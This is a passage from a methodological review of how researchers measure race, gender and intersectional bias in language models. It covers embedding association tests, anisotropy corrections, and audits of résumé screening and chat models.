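van Loon and colleagues call the WEAT result a complete artefact, which is a little stronger than their data allow. With 214 areas, a coefficient has a standard error of at least about 0.07, so a real association of 0.10 could easily fail to reach significance. For segregation, the coefficient is the same whether they control for population share or for name frequency. Their local embeddings also come from far less text than GloVe or BERT. Still, the study gives good reason to distrust any comparison in which one group's names are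 much rarer, and most intersectional tests fit that description.

### Removing the dominant directions

The simplest correction for anisotropy removes the directions in which the vectors vary most. An analyst collects many vectors from one layer, subtracts their average μ, finds the top principal components u₁ to uₖ, and subtracts each vector's extent along them:

x′ = (x − μ) − Σ [uᵢ · (x − μ)] uᵢ

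In the example with the shared coordinate of 50, subtracting the average is enough to remove it.

Wolfe and Caliskan applied this correction to GPT-2's top layer in the VAST test. The correlation with human ratings reached 0.87 in layer 8 with two directions removed. After the correction, eight of ten WEAT tests on GPT-2 also showed larger effects in the stereotypical direction, so its apparently low bias was partly a measurement failure.

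VAST also found that GPT-2 represents the words it splits less well than those it keeps whole, a problem that this correction does not address. Scores for whole words had a correlation of 0.70 with human ratings before the first layer of processing, while the best correlation for split words in any layer was 0.46. If a model represents split words this poorly, its scores for split names will be noisier than its scores for whole ones. African American women's names are among those that models most often split.

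The analyst has to judge how many directions to remove, because removing too few leaves the distortion in place and removing too many may erase real associations. Trying several values and reporting only one could also influence the result.

### Projecting onto a pleasantness direction

In *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023) use a linear classifier instead of cosine similarity. They train it to separate the vectors of pleasant and unpleasant words. Its weights form a vector v that points from unpleasant to pleasant, and a word's pleasantness is the dot product of its vector with v. During training, the classifier can learn to give little weight to large coordinates that don't help separate the two lists.

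Success on the training words is weak evidence, because a linear boundary can nearly always separate a few dozen points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, however they are labeled. Human ratings of words outside the training set provide more useful evidence. In the top layer of GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, the projection had a correlation of 0.81 with those ratings, compared with 0.56 for cosine similarity. The projection also did better in the upper layers of the other four models tested.

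The method also handles context differently. Each sentence describes a person with many group words at once, covering race, gender, class, religion, weight and other categories, and ends in "person". The analyst changes one group word, such as "affluent" to "destitute", and measures how far the vector for "person" moves along v. Because the test word is always "person", its frequency and the way it is split into tokens are the same for every group, but the group words can still differ in both.

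The largest average effect sizes across the five models were 0.60 for "cisgender" over "transgender", 0.48 for "affluent" over "destitute" and 0.42 for "heterosexual" over "homosexual". Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues also ranked GPT-Neo's sentences by pleasantness. In the least pleasant tenth, more than 99 percent contained "homosexual" and more than 93 percent contained "transgender", so at least 92 percent contained both. In the most pleasant tenth, more than 90 percent contained "heterosexual" and more than 70 percent contained "cisgender".

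Every sentence combines several identities, but these results do not test for an interaction between them. Each effect size averages over all the other categories, and additive effects alone could produce the ranking. Researchers could use the same projections to test for an interaction, for example by comparing the gap between "affluent" and "destitute" in sentences about Black women with the same gap for Black men, White women and White men. Researchers have since applied the projection to more recent models, for example in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

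### Whitening the vectors before the test

Whitening rescales the whole space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. The version that Ono and colleagues use, zero-phase component analysis (ZCA), changes the original vectors as little as possible while achieving this. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw up to 100,000 samples from a collection of Wikipedia articles and compute their vectors in the model.
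2. Compute the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each pair of coordinates varies together.
3. Transform every name and attribute vector x into z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ).
4. Run WEAT on the transformed vectors.

If the coordinates were unrelated, step 3 would just subtract each coordinate's average and divide by its standard deviation. A coordinate that varies by 20 and one that varies by 0.5 would then count equally. The procedure adds 0.001 to the variance in each principal direction before inverting it, to keep tiny variances from producing huge values.

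After whitening, the average similarity of random vectors in GPT-2 fell from 0.997 to 0.001. More importantly, cosine similarity agreed better with human judgments of which words are related. On WordSim-353, a set of 353 rated word pairs, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.26 to 0.62 for GPT-2 and from 0.56 to 0.66 for BERT.

Ono and colleagues then ran the ten standard WEAT tests on seven models. For contextual models, they averaged each word's top-layer vectors over up to 20 sentences, so each test gives a single effect size (d) rather than a distribution. The table shows the effect sizes for three of the models before and after whitening.

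| Test | GloVe | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects, pleasantness | 1.17 → 1.18 | 0.69 → 1.10 | 0.25 → 1.13 |
| Instruments / weapons, pleasantness | 1.30 → 1.16 | 0.34 → 1.11 | −0.87 → 1.05 |
| European / African American names, version 1 | 0.95 → 0.24 | 0.55 → −0.30 | 1.24 → 0.57 |
| The same, version 2 | 1.32 → 0.81 | 1.19 → 0.31 | 0.94 → −0.33 |
| The same, version 3 | 1.32 → 0.81 | 1.18 → 0.41 | 0.91 → −0.27 |
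| Male / female names, career and family | 1.72 → 1.63 | 0.99 → 1.21 | 0.30 → 0.59 |
| Mathematics / arts, gender | 1.28 → 1.27 | 1.54 → 1.51 | −0.58 → 0.69 |
| Science / arts, gender | 1.09 → 0.94 | 0.48 → 1.15 | −0.54 → 0.81 |
| Mental / physical disease | 1.30 → 1.08 | 0.92 → 0.83 | −0.01 → 1.55 |
| Young / old people's names, pleasantness | 0.75 → 0.39 | 1.45 → 1.00 | 1.25 → 1.15 |

The first two rows provide the second experiment needed to explain GPT-2's scores. Only the geometry changes, while the sentences and the averaging stay the same. Both controls go from failure to a large effect in the expected direction, which is strong evidence that GPT-2 had learned these harmless associations and that cosine similarity did not detect them.

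The race tests moved the other way, with eight results losing significance after whitening. Across all tests and all seven models, 12 of the 70 results lost significance and ten gained it. Ono and colleagues do not know why the losses were concentrated in the race tests. Name frequency is a plausible cause, because earlier studies found that the dominant directions in static embeddings partly encode how common words are, and whitening shrinks those directions. No one can confirm this from the published results because the procedure did not match the names for frequency.

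The eight losses are also not eight separate findings. Four of them come from versions 2 and 3 of the race test in BERT and GPT-2, and the code may have used the same attribute words for both versions. In GloVe and word2vec, the two versions give identical effect sizes to two decimal places, before and after whitening, although one has 25 words in each attribute list and the other has eight. If the code did use the same words, version 3 adds no information.

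Whitening can also distort the measured effects. In a version of RoBERTa retrained to spread its sentence vectors apart, whitening reduced the effect for instruments and weapons from 1.47 to 0.15. That association is well established, so whitening probably amplified noise, since it gives directions with almost no variation the same weight as all the others. The race effects grew in the same model, but that increase is hard to trust when the control association nearly disappeared.

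Ono and colleagues did not run the intersectional tests or CEAT, though the method would work with both. An analyst with stored CEAT vectors could estimate μ and Σ once, transform every vector and repeat the sampling. It is still unknown whether GPT-2's near-zero result on test I1 would become large and positive, like its controls, or shrink, like its race effects.

### Checks to run before interpreting a score

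Researchers should first test harmless associations as controls, using the same layer, sentences and extraction method as the bias test. If a model does not place flowers closer to pleasant words than it places insects, its low score on an intersectional test is not evidence of low bias. Human ratings make a more sensitive control because they cover hundreds of words. Some of those words should be ones the model splits into several tokens, because a control of only common, whole words could succeed even if the vectors for split names are unreliable.

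The analyst should also repeat the test in several layers and use the controls to decide which layer to emphasise. Wolfe and Caliskan chose layers this way for their study of names. Agreement with human ratings was highest in layer 9 for BERT (0.88) and layer 7 for GPT-2 (0.86), so the top layer, which CEAT uses, was not the best choice for either model. Choosing the layer with the largest bias would exaggerate the result. The analyst should report the original scores next to any corrected ones, as Ono and colleagues recommend, so that readers can see which findings depend on the correction.

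For names, all four groups need similar frequencies and similar numbers of pieces, because if only two groups are matched, these differences can still affect the interaction contrast. The standard lists of 12 names are too short for this, but *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) provides a larger pool of 5,748 first names from American voter files. Matching can also introduce new differences, since a European American woman's name as rare as Lakisha may be old-fashioned or foreign and so signal age or origin as well. With hundreds of names per group, the analyst can instead keep ordinary names and adjust the scores statistically for frequency and number of pieces.

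An even easier check is a placebo test that compares common European American women's names with rare ones, using the same attribute words as in the main test. Both lists represent the same race and gender, so a large d would show that rarity alone can produce much of an apparent group difference.

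## Whether embedding scores predict what systems do

Even a score that passes all these checks is an intrinsic measure, so it describes only a model's vectors. Extrinsic measures record what a system does in a particular task, such as how often a hiring program recommends women compared with men. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) concludes from earlier comparisons that intrinsic measures are not enough to show how a bias will appear in a model's outputs.

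### What a correlation would require

To test whether embedding scores predict a system's behavior, a researcher measures both in several models, or in several versions of one model. If the scores are a good predictor, models with higher scores should also make more unequal decisions.

The correlation can be low even when a link exists. Both measures must concern the same groups and the same association, since a score for career and family words has little bearing on whether a filter flags comments about women as abusive. Both must also vary, because no score can correlate with decisions that are equally fair in every model. Random error in either measure lowers the correlation further:

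observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

If the true correlation is 0.8 and each measure has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.4. This matters in practice for CEAT because its results can change considerably from one collection of sentences to another.

A high correlation between embedding scores and biased decisions does not prove that the vectors cause the decisions. The text a model learns from and the data a company later uses to adapt it may contain the same stereotypes, which would raise both measures. Testing for causation requires changing the vectors and checking whether the decisions change.

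### Tests on static embeddings

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, ran this kind of test on hundreds of trained models. They trained word2vec and fastText embeddings on English and Spanish text and measured their bias with WEAT. They strengthened or weakened the bias by removing up to 5 percent of the training text or by moving the finished vectors closer together or farther apart. After each change, they built a system on the embedding and measured how much its accuracy differed between groups.

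Each system either detected hate speech or did coreference resolution, which means working out which person a pronoun refers to. Coreference resolution was tested only in English. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues looked at precision, the share of a system's positive answers that are correct, and recall, the share of true instances that it finds.

No correlation between WEAT scores and gaps in system performance held across tasks, languages and embeddings. The clearest exception was English coreference with word2vec, where WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the gaps in both precision and recall. That task uses many of the same career words as WEAT, so the two measures were unusually well matched. For English hate speech detection, the correlation with the recall gap depended on how the embeddings' bias was changed. It was moderately positive when the finished vectors were adjusted,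 moderately negative when the training text was changed, and absent when the data were pooled.

The systems also differed before any adjustment. The fastText system's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than for hate speech against women, while the word2vec system's was 4 points lower. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise against using WEAT to judge whether a debiasing method works. They tested one kind of bias at a time, so their results don't directly apply to intersectional groups.

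### CEAT and the behaviour of 19 language models

In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) included CEAT in a comparison of 19 models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. For each model, they computed a score for every group in a category, such as race, and used the variance of those scores as a measure of the model's bias. They did the same with measures of behaviour, then correlated the two variances across models.

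CEAT's standard attributes are pleasant and unpleasant words, but several of the behaviour measures concern toxic language. Cao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words. Each cell in the table gives the correlation with the standard words first and with the new words second.

| Behaviour | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms in toxicity detection | −0.12 / 0.04 | −0.06 / 0.08 | 0.28 / 0.42 |
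| False alarms in hate speech detection | −0.12 / 0.17 | −0.05 / 0.49 | 0.23 / 0.43 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 / 0.91 | 0.41 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.56 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 / −0.46 | 0.67 / −0.18 | −0.42 / 0.38 |

Matching the words to the behaviour raises the correlation between gender bias in CEAT and in the toxicity of generated text from 0.21 to 0.91, but the correlation for race stays at 0.41. The results for generated text cover only 12 models, because the other seven were unsuitable for writing text. To be significant at the 5 percent level, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 with 12 models, or 0.46 with 19. Three of the 24 correlations are significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

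Using the variance also discards the direction of a bias. A model that links women with toxic words gets the same value as one that links men with them equally strongly. The behaviour measures can also change with generation settings. When Cao and colleagues doubled GPT-2's temperature, which controls how random its output is, the share of negative sentences rose from 4.6 to 15.6 percent. A weak correlation with such a measure therefore does not necessarily mean that CEAT is flawed.

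### Changing the model before or during fine-tuning

Companies often adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model's existing biases survive fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to predict people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies and to detect toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages. They measured intrinsic bias using the model's predictions in template sentences, not CEAT.

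Steed and colleagues found that intrinsic and extrinsic bias were correlated, at 0.43 across 28 occupations and 0.59 across the identity terms in the comments, but changing the model before fine-tuning hardly changed its decisions. After a procedure that reduced the intrinsic bias, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she", even though the researchers had deleted the pronouns. When they started from random weights instead of a pre-trained model, the gaps across occupations still had a correlation of 0.93 with the original gaps.

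Most of the bias in occupations followed the fine-tuning data. A 10 percent rise in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation went with a 6.5 percent rise in the classifier's success on women relative to men. But pre-training did matter in one experiment. After Steed and colleagues deleted every comment mentioning an identity term from the toxicity data, the pre-trained model's gaps still had a correlation of 0.93 with the original ones, compared with 0.09 without pre-training. RoBERTa had apparently learned to associate words such as "gay" with toxicity during pre-training.

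In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) reduced bias during fine-tuning and tested how this changed the vectors, using CEAT and a measure called compression. Compression is higher when a small classifier can more easily predict gender from the vectors.

The table shows their results for predicting occupations with RoBERTa. The behaviour column gives the correlation, across occupations, between the share of women in an occupation and the classifier's gender gap in recognising it. A value of zero would mean that the gap doesn't tend to rise or fall with the share of women.

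| Fine-tuning data | CEAT | Compression | Behaviour | Behaviour after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 0.22 | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by repeating examples | 0.29 | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by removing examples | 0.22 | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 0.23 | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Removing examples to balance the data cut the behaviour measure by more than half, while CEAT stayed at 0.22. Orgad and colleagues then froze the language model and used the original data to retrain only the last layer, which turns the vectors into an answer. The behaviour measure returned to 0.70. Training on the balanced data had mostly changed how the system used the vectors and left the gender information in them.

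CEAT explained at most 8 percent of the variance between versions of the model on any extrinsic measure for this task. On coreference, it explained up to 36 percent, while compression explained up to 84 percent. After retraining, CEAT explained at most about 1 percent on coreference. Orgad and colleagues suggest that compression may have an advantage because they computed it from the same text as the task, while CEAT used unrelated sentences. Sampling CEAT's sentences from biographies would make the comparison fairer.

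None of these works tested whether the spread of CEAT's effect sizes predicts system behaviour. Cao's and Orgad's groups both used summary scores, so their negative results are stronger evidence against using the mean to predict behaviour than against using the distribution.

### Tests on newer models

More recent findings are still mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports that some researchers found weak links in fine-tuned models, while others found stronger ones in models adapted with prompts and in tasks such as summarising text. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes some of the disagreement to mismatched measures and proposes using the same kind of measure on both sides of the comparison.

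Some intrinsic measures do agree with behaviour. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) introduces one called BiasLens, which correlated positively with every behaviour measure tested on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. Its correlations with SEAT were 0.79 and 0.73, but that comparison included only occupations with a significant bias, so it doesn't show how well the two agree on weaker associations.

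*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight chat models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Chilean surnames that suggest high social status. It measured association from the models' answers instead of their vectors. Each model divided 100 points among levels of university prestige or types of secondary school for a given surname. Each model also scored profiles of applicants for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid. These profiles had identical qualifications but different surnames.

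Seven of the eight models gave significantly more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones, and the largest gap was 62 points, in Gemini 3.6 Flash. In five models, including Gemini, the effect on decisions was negligible, within 0.10 standard deviations of zero. Across all eight, the correlation between the association and the effect on decisions was 0.20.

That correlation is weak evidence by itself, because with eight models its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, and the decisions varied so little that there was almost nothing to predict. The result for Gemini is more informative, because a very strong association had no noticeable effect on the scores. It shows that a model can associate a name with a status without acting on it, at least when the profile contains plenty of relevant evidence.

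### When the embedding makes the decision

The link is much more direct when a system ranks people by their embeddings. Many recruitment systems turn a résumé and a job description into vectors and rank candidates by how similar the two are. As *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) points out, any bias in those vectors affects the ranking before the employer applies any other rule.

If both vectors have length one, the similarity between a résumé r and a job description j is the dot product r · j. Changing only the name on the résumé gives a new vector r′, and the score changes by:

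change in score = (r′ − r) · j

The same change of name can therefore raise a candidate's score for one job and lower it for another. CEAT does not measure this effect, because it compares single words and the recruitment system compares whole documents.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, measured it directly:

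1. They collected 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, including accountants, engineers and secondary school teachers.
2. They put a name at the top of each résumé, using 20 first names for each of four groups (Black women, Black men, White women and White men) and the surname Williams throughout.
3. They embedded the documents with three models built on Mistral-7B, an open language model, and averaged each similarity over ten versions of the search instruction.
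4. For each job description, they selected the 10 percent of résumés with the highest similarity.
5. For each model and occupation, they tested whether the selected résumés were divided equally between the groups. This made 27 tests for each comparison.

Matching résumés to job descriptions within each occupation gives 39,814 pairs. With 80 names, that is about 3.2 million comparisons for each model. The table shows the percentage of tests with a significant preference.

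| Comparison | First group preferred | Second group preferred | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White / Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men's / women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men / White women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White women / Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women / Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men / Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

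These percentages are easy to misread as selection rates. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) themselves write in their Brookings Institution summary, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, that résumés with Black men's names "were selected 0% of the time" compared with White men's. The figure means that Black men had no significant advantage in any of the 27 tests. Selection rates of 9 percent for Black men and 11 percent for White men in every test could produce this result.

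The significance tests also treat the selected résumés as independent, although the same names and résumés recur thousands of times. The first row cannot be a simple count of 27 tests, since 8.6 percent of 27 is 2.3, which is not a whole number.

The results suggest an interaction between race and gender. Black women's names were selected significantly more often than Black men's in 18 tests and significantly less often in four, while White women's names were selected significantly more often than White men's in seven and significantly less often in five. Race also made more difference among men than among women. Confirming the interaction would require each group's average selection rate, because counts of significant results don't show the size of the gaps.

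The gender results are hard to reconcile. Fourteen of the pooled gender tests favored men's names, but men were favored over women of the same race in at most nine. At least five pooled tests therefore favored men when there was no significant preference for men within either racial group. This may be partly because combining the groups changes which résumés rank in the top 10 percent.

### Name frequency and the length of the résumé

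Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large text collection as the Black men's names, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When they instead used White names about as common as the Black men's names, the main racial result reversed. Black names led in 51.9 percent of the tests and White names in 22.2 percent.

The original result could still matter to applicants. If a system penalises rare names, and Black applicants have rarer names on average, they lose interviews whatever the cause. But the reversal makes it doubtful that the models generally favour White people. Wilson and Caliskan did not repeat the intersectional comparisons with the matched names, so it is unclear whether Black men would still come last.

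Name frequency is unlikely to explain the preference for Black women over Black men. In Wilson and Caliskan's table of names, the median Black woman's name occurs about 500,000 times and the median Black man's name about 1.8 million times, although they describe the two lists as roughly equal in frequency. If common names have an advantage, it should have favoured the men.

The results also depend on how much text surrounds the name. When the résumés contained only a name and a job title, the share of tests favoring Black names rose from 8.6 to 33.3 percent, and the share favoring women's names rose from 11.1 to 33.3 percent. An audit that uses very short résumés could therefore mislead an employer about how a system treats full ones.

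### Later audits of hiring systems

*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) improves on this design by using 100 names per group, binned by frequency. It also swaps names within a group, for example one White woman's name for another, to measure how much the ranking changes when race and gender stay the same. Without this baseline, an auditor could mistake a system's general sensitivity to names for discrimination.

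Text can still reveal gender after names are removed. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) embedded biographies from 24,000 synthetic résumés with nine models. With names, pronouns and titles removed, a classifier could still predict gender with 74.5 to 80.2 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An audit that only changes names would miss any bias from the remaining text.

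Audits of chat models find different results, though they measure generated answers rather than similarity. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested thirteen models on paired résumés. Only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured men, by 1.92 percentage points. It was also the only one to favour White candidates. Two models had no significant gender gap, and the other ten favoured women, by as much as 5.80 points in Claude 3 Haiku.

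*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested whether race and gender interact by having six models play job seekers and rate their interest in job advertisements. When the wording subtly excluded some groups, average interest was almost identical for simulated Black women (6.80 out of 10) and Black men (6.78). The gender gap did not differ significantly between racial groups. This contradicts the pattern in Wilson and Caliskan's study, but rating one's own interest in a job is a very different task from screening applicants.

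### Two job families with a mean of zero

Wilson and Caliskan's results also varied by occupation. Black names were favored only for secondary school teachers and miscellaneous managers, and women's names only for engineers, sales workers and marketing managers. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) also found that a chatbot's response to names depended on the position. For example, one model rated a human resources résumé higher when it had a woman's name, but not when it had a man's.

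An average over many kinds of text can hide such differences completely. Suppose a recruitment system screens equally qualified African American women and European American men for care work and engineering. For each type of work, 50 people from each group apply, and the system selects the 20 applicants with the highest similarity scores. Scores within each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. The women's average is 0.03 higher than the men's for care work and 0.03 lower for engineering.

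| Job family | Women's mean score minus men's | African American women selected | European American men selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care work | +0.03 | 14 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| Engineering | −0.03 | 6 of 50 | 14 of 50 |
| Both together | 0 | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

The mean effect is zero and the overall selection rates are equal. But an engineering firm uses the system only on engineering résumés, where a man is more than twice as likely to be selected as an equally qualified woman. These overall figures also don't show that the system steers each group towards a stereotypical occupation.

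An employer needs to know the effect in the kind of text that its own system processes. If CEAT scores vary widely across Reddit comments, that is a reason to check whether they also vary across résumés, but it doesn't prove that they do. The employer should run the test on its own job descriptions and realistic résumés, and report the spread for each job family as well as the mean.

### What an internal measure can still reveal

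Defenders of intrinsic measures reply that one task shows only part of what a model has learned. A bias that is harmless in one system may cause harm when someone reuses the model for another purpose. Orgad and colleagues' experiment supports this, since a system that seemed much fairer became biased again after they retrained its last layer. Measuring compression beforehand indicated this risk, which the behaviour measures did not detect.

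There is also evidence that changes to a model can carry over to later tasks. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes fine-tuning a model to reduce bias, then fine-tuning it again for a new task with no further correction, and reports that the approach is effective. Steed and colleagues interpret this as further evidence that fine-tuning can partly overwrite earlier biases, so the result supports the defenders only in part.

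Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues criticize the older tests but still recommend WEAT for describing bias in human texts, where no decision is involved. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that many intrinsic measures are incompatible with one another, but it recommends using several of them together with tests of the actual task.

The reply is weaker as a defence of CEAT in particular. In the retraining experiment, compression revealed the hidden bias, while CEAT gave almost the same score to the original model and the one that only seemed fairer. Compression is also limited, because a model may represent gender without treating anyone unfairly. To show that CEAT can reveal hidden bias, researchers would need to compute it on a task's own text and check whether it predicts which models become biased again after retraining.

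## Applying the approach to current chat models

CEAT needs a model's internal vectors, which the companies behind the most widely used chat systems do not release. Outside researchers can only send these systems text and read the replies. They can still run CEAT on open-weight models, which anyone can download, but chat models also differ from BERT and GPT-2 in how they are trained and used.

Developers pretrain a chat model on ordinary text, then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. This further training usually stops the model from giving openly prejudiced answers, though the underlying associations may remain. For a chat model, the context around the words of interest is a prompt, which also contains instructions and a question. The same prompt can produce different replies, because the software picks each word at random from the model's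 probabilities unless someone sets the temperature to zero.

Most published tests use models from 2025 or earlier. Their results are for models that newer ones have replaced, but the same methods apply to the newer models.

### Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself

Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, measure how far a group's associations move when a developer fine-tunes a model. Fine-tuning rearranges the whole vector space, so vectors from before and after are hard to compare directly. The method gets around this by describing each sentence through its similarity to a fixed set of other sentences, called anchors:

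1. Collect 1,000 neutral anchor sentences, some sentences about one group, and positive and negative sentences such as "This person is trustworthy" and "This person is unreliable".
2. Run all of them through the model and average the last layer's vectors over each sentence.
3. Replace each sentence's vector with the list of its cosine similarities to the anchors. With only two anchors, a sentence might become (0.8, 0.3).
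4. For each sentence about the group, subtract its average distance to the positive sentences from its average distance to the negative ones.
5. Average the results to get the group's score, B.
6. Do the same with the reference model and take the difference:

ΔB = B(fine-tuned model) − B(reference model)

A negative ΔB means that the group has moved towards the negative sentences.

To test the method, Jeliński and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on harmful and on harmless data. They then blended the harmful and harmless versions of each model in different proportions to produce a range of models from safe to harmful. ΔB correlated significantly with changes in the models' output in 15 of 18 settings. The strongest correlation was −0.84, for Llama's agreement with stereotypes. The correlations were weakest for Gemma, the smallest model.

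Jeliński and colleagues also trained 21 versions of Llama separately instead of blending them. The correlation with ΔB was −0.87 for agreement with stereotypes but only −0.38 for toxic text. In these models, ΔB and agreement with stereotypes both jumped when the share of harmful training data rose from zero to 10 percent, so the high correlation mostly reflects the difference between some harmful data and none. They therefore recommend ΔB for detecting that a model has become more biased, but warn that it does not identify which groups are affected.

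ΔB is a mean, so opposite shifts among a group's sentences can cancel out. The program has already computed a value for each sentence, so it could print the distribution without computing anything more for each sentence.

The method has not yet been applied to intersectional groups, but ΔB is not divided by a standard deviation, so the values for African American women, African American men, European American women and European American men can be added and subtracted to give an interaction contrast. An audit takes about three minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 9 to 156 minutes for the tests of model output.

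### Pleasantness across 4,096 descriptions

Zhang and colleagues do report a measure of spread. They studied self-reflection, in which a model reviews its own answer, in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For this they used the pleasantness projection of Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues. Each of their sentences describes a person with one word from each of 12 pairs, such as young or old, affluent or destitute, and white or black. This gives 2¹² = 4,096 descriptions.

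Zhang and colleagues first asked the model to judge whether a description matched common expectations. They then asked it to check its understanding for stereotypes and repeated the description. They measured the pleasantness of the vector for "person" before and after this review. When a word was split into pieces, they used the last piece because it agreed best with human ratings in tests of the projection, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.87, compared with 0.37 to 0.71 for the first piece.

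Zhang and colleagues measured overall bias as the variance of pleasantness across all the descriptions. With self-reflection, this variance fell by 73 to 88 percent on average, depending on the model. For each pair of words, they also divided the gap in mean pleasantness by the standard deviation over all descriptions, which has the same form as d. This standardised gap shrank in only 53 to 70 percent of cases, and in every model it grew for some categories. They conclude that self-reflection can amplify particular biases.

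The standardised gap can grow even when the actual gap shrinks. In Llama 3.1, the variance fell by 88 percent, so the standard deviation fell to about 35 percent of its earlier value. If a category's standardised gap doubled, its actual gap would still be about 30 percent smaller than before.

The 12 standardised gaps also cannot all shrink freely. Over the complete set of descriptions, their squares obey a fixed relation:

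d₁² + d₂² + … + d₁₂² = 4 × (share of the variance that the separate category effects explain)

If the categories' effects simply add up, the sum is exactly 4, so when one gap falls, another must rise. Some of the reported amplification may therefore come from the arithmetic. The same relation gives an easy test for interactions, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work. Dividing the sum by 4 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the share of the variance that comes from combinations of categories.

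The model's answers are better evidence of an uneven effect because they do not depend on a standard deviation. Llama 3 initially classified many descriptions as contrary to expectations. After the review, it changed 86.5 percent of these answers to "cannot be evaluated" when the person was heterosexual, but only 48.1 percent when the person was homosexual.

The models ran once at temperature zero, so this spread comes entirely from the descriptions. The descriptions are artificial, since few real sentences describe a person with 12 adjectives in a row.

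### Sorting words when the vectors are closed

For closed models, Bai and colleagues (2025) turned the IAT into a prompt. Liang and Mahmoud (2025), in *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, reproduce the procedure. The prompt lists words in random order, for example seven about offices and seven about weddings, and asks the model to write one of two names, such as Ben or Julia, after each word. The score is:

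score = share of office words given to Ben + share of wedding words given to Julia − 1

A completely stereotypical answer scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and a completely reversed one scores −1. If Ben gets five of the seven office words and Julia gets three of the seven wedding words, the score is 5/7 + 3/7 − 1 = 0.14. A model that writes "Julia" after every word scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so a general preference for one name does not count as bias.

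Bai and colleagues tested models that showed little bias when asked directly and found significant bias in the expected direction for 15 of 21 stereotypes. Liang and Mahmoud applied the test to GPT-4 in five languages. Age showed the least bias in direct questions but the most in word sorting.

A researcher could make the career and family test intersectional by changing only the names, running it once with Latoya and Jamal and again with Emily and Brad. The difference between the two average scores would show whether the gender stereotype is stronger for one ethnic group, as the interaction contrast does for vectors.

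### Reasoning lowers the mean more than the spread

Many newer chat models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the word-sorting test with and without this reasoning. They used the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias and ran each test 50 times, changing the names and the order of the words every time.

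Apsel and Jones report the means in the table. The standard deviations are estimates from their confidence intervals, assuming that each of the 750 runs per condition counted as one observation. They write that they averaged the runs before testing, but their reported degrees of freedom match individual runs.

| Models | Mean without reasoning | Mean with reasoning | Standard deviation without | Standard deviation with |
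|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Reasoning cut the mean by more than two thirds in the OpenAI and Anthropic models and made no significant difference in the other two. The OpenAI comparison involves two separate models, so reasoning may not be the only cause. For Llama, "reasoning" was just an instruction to think step by step.

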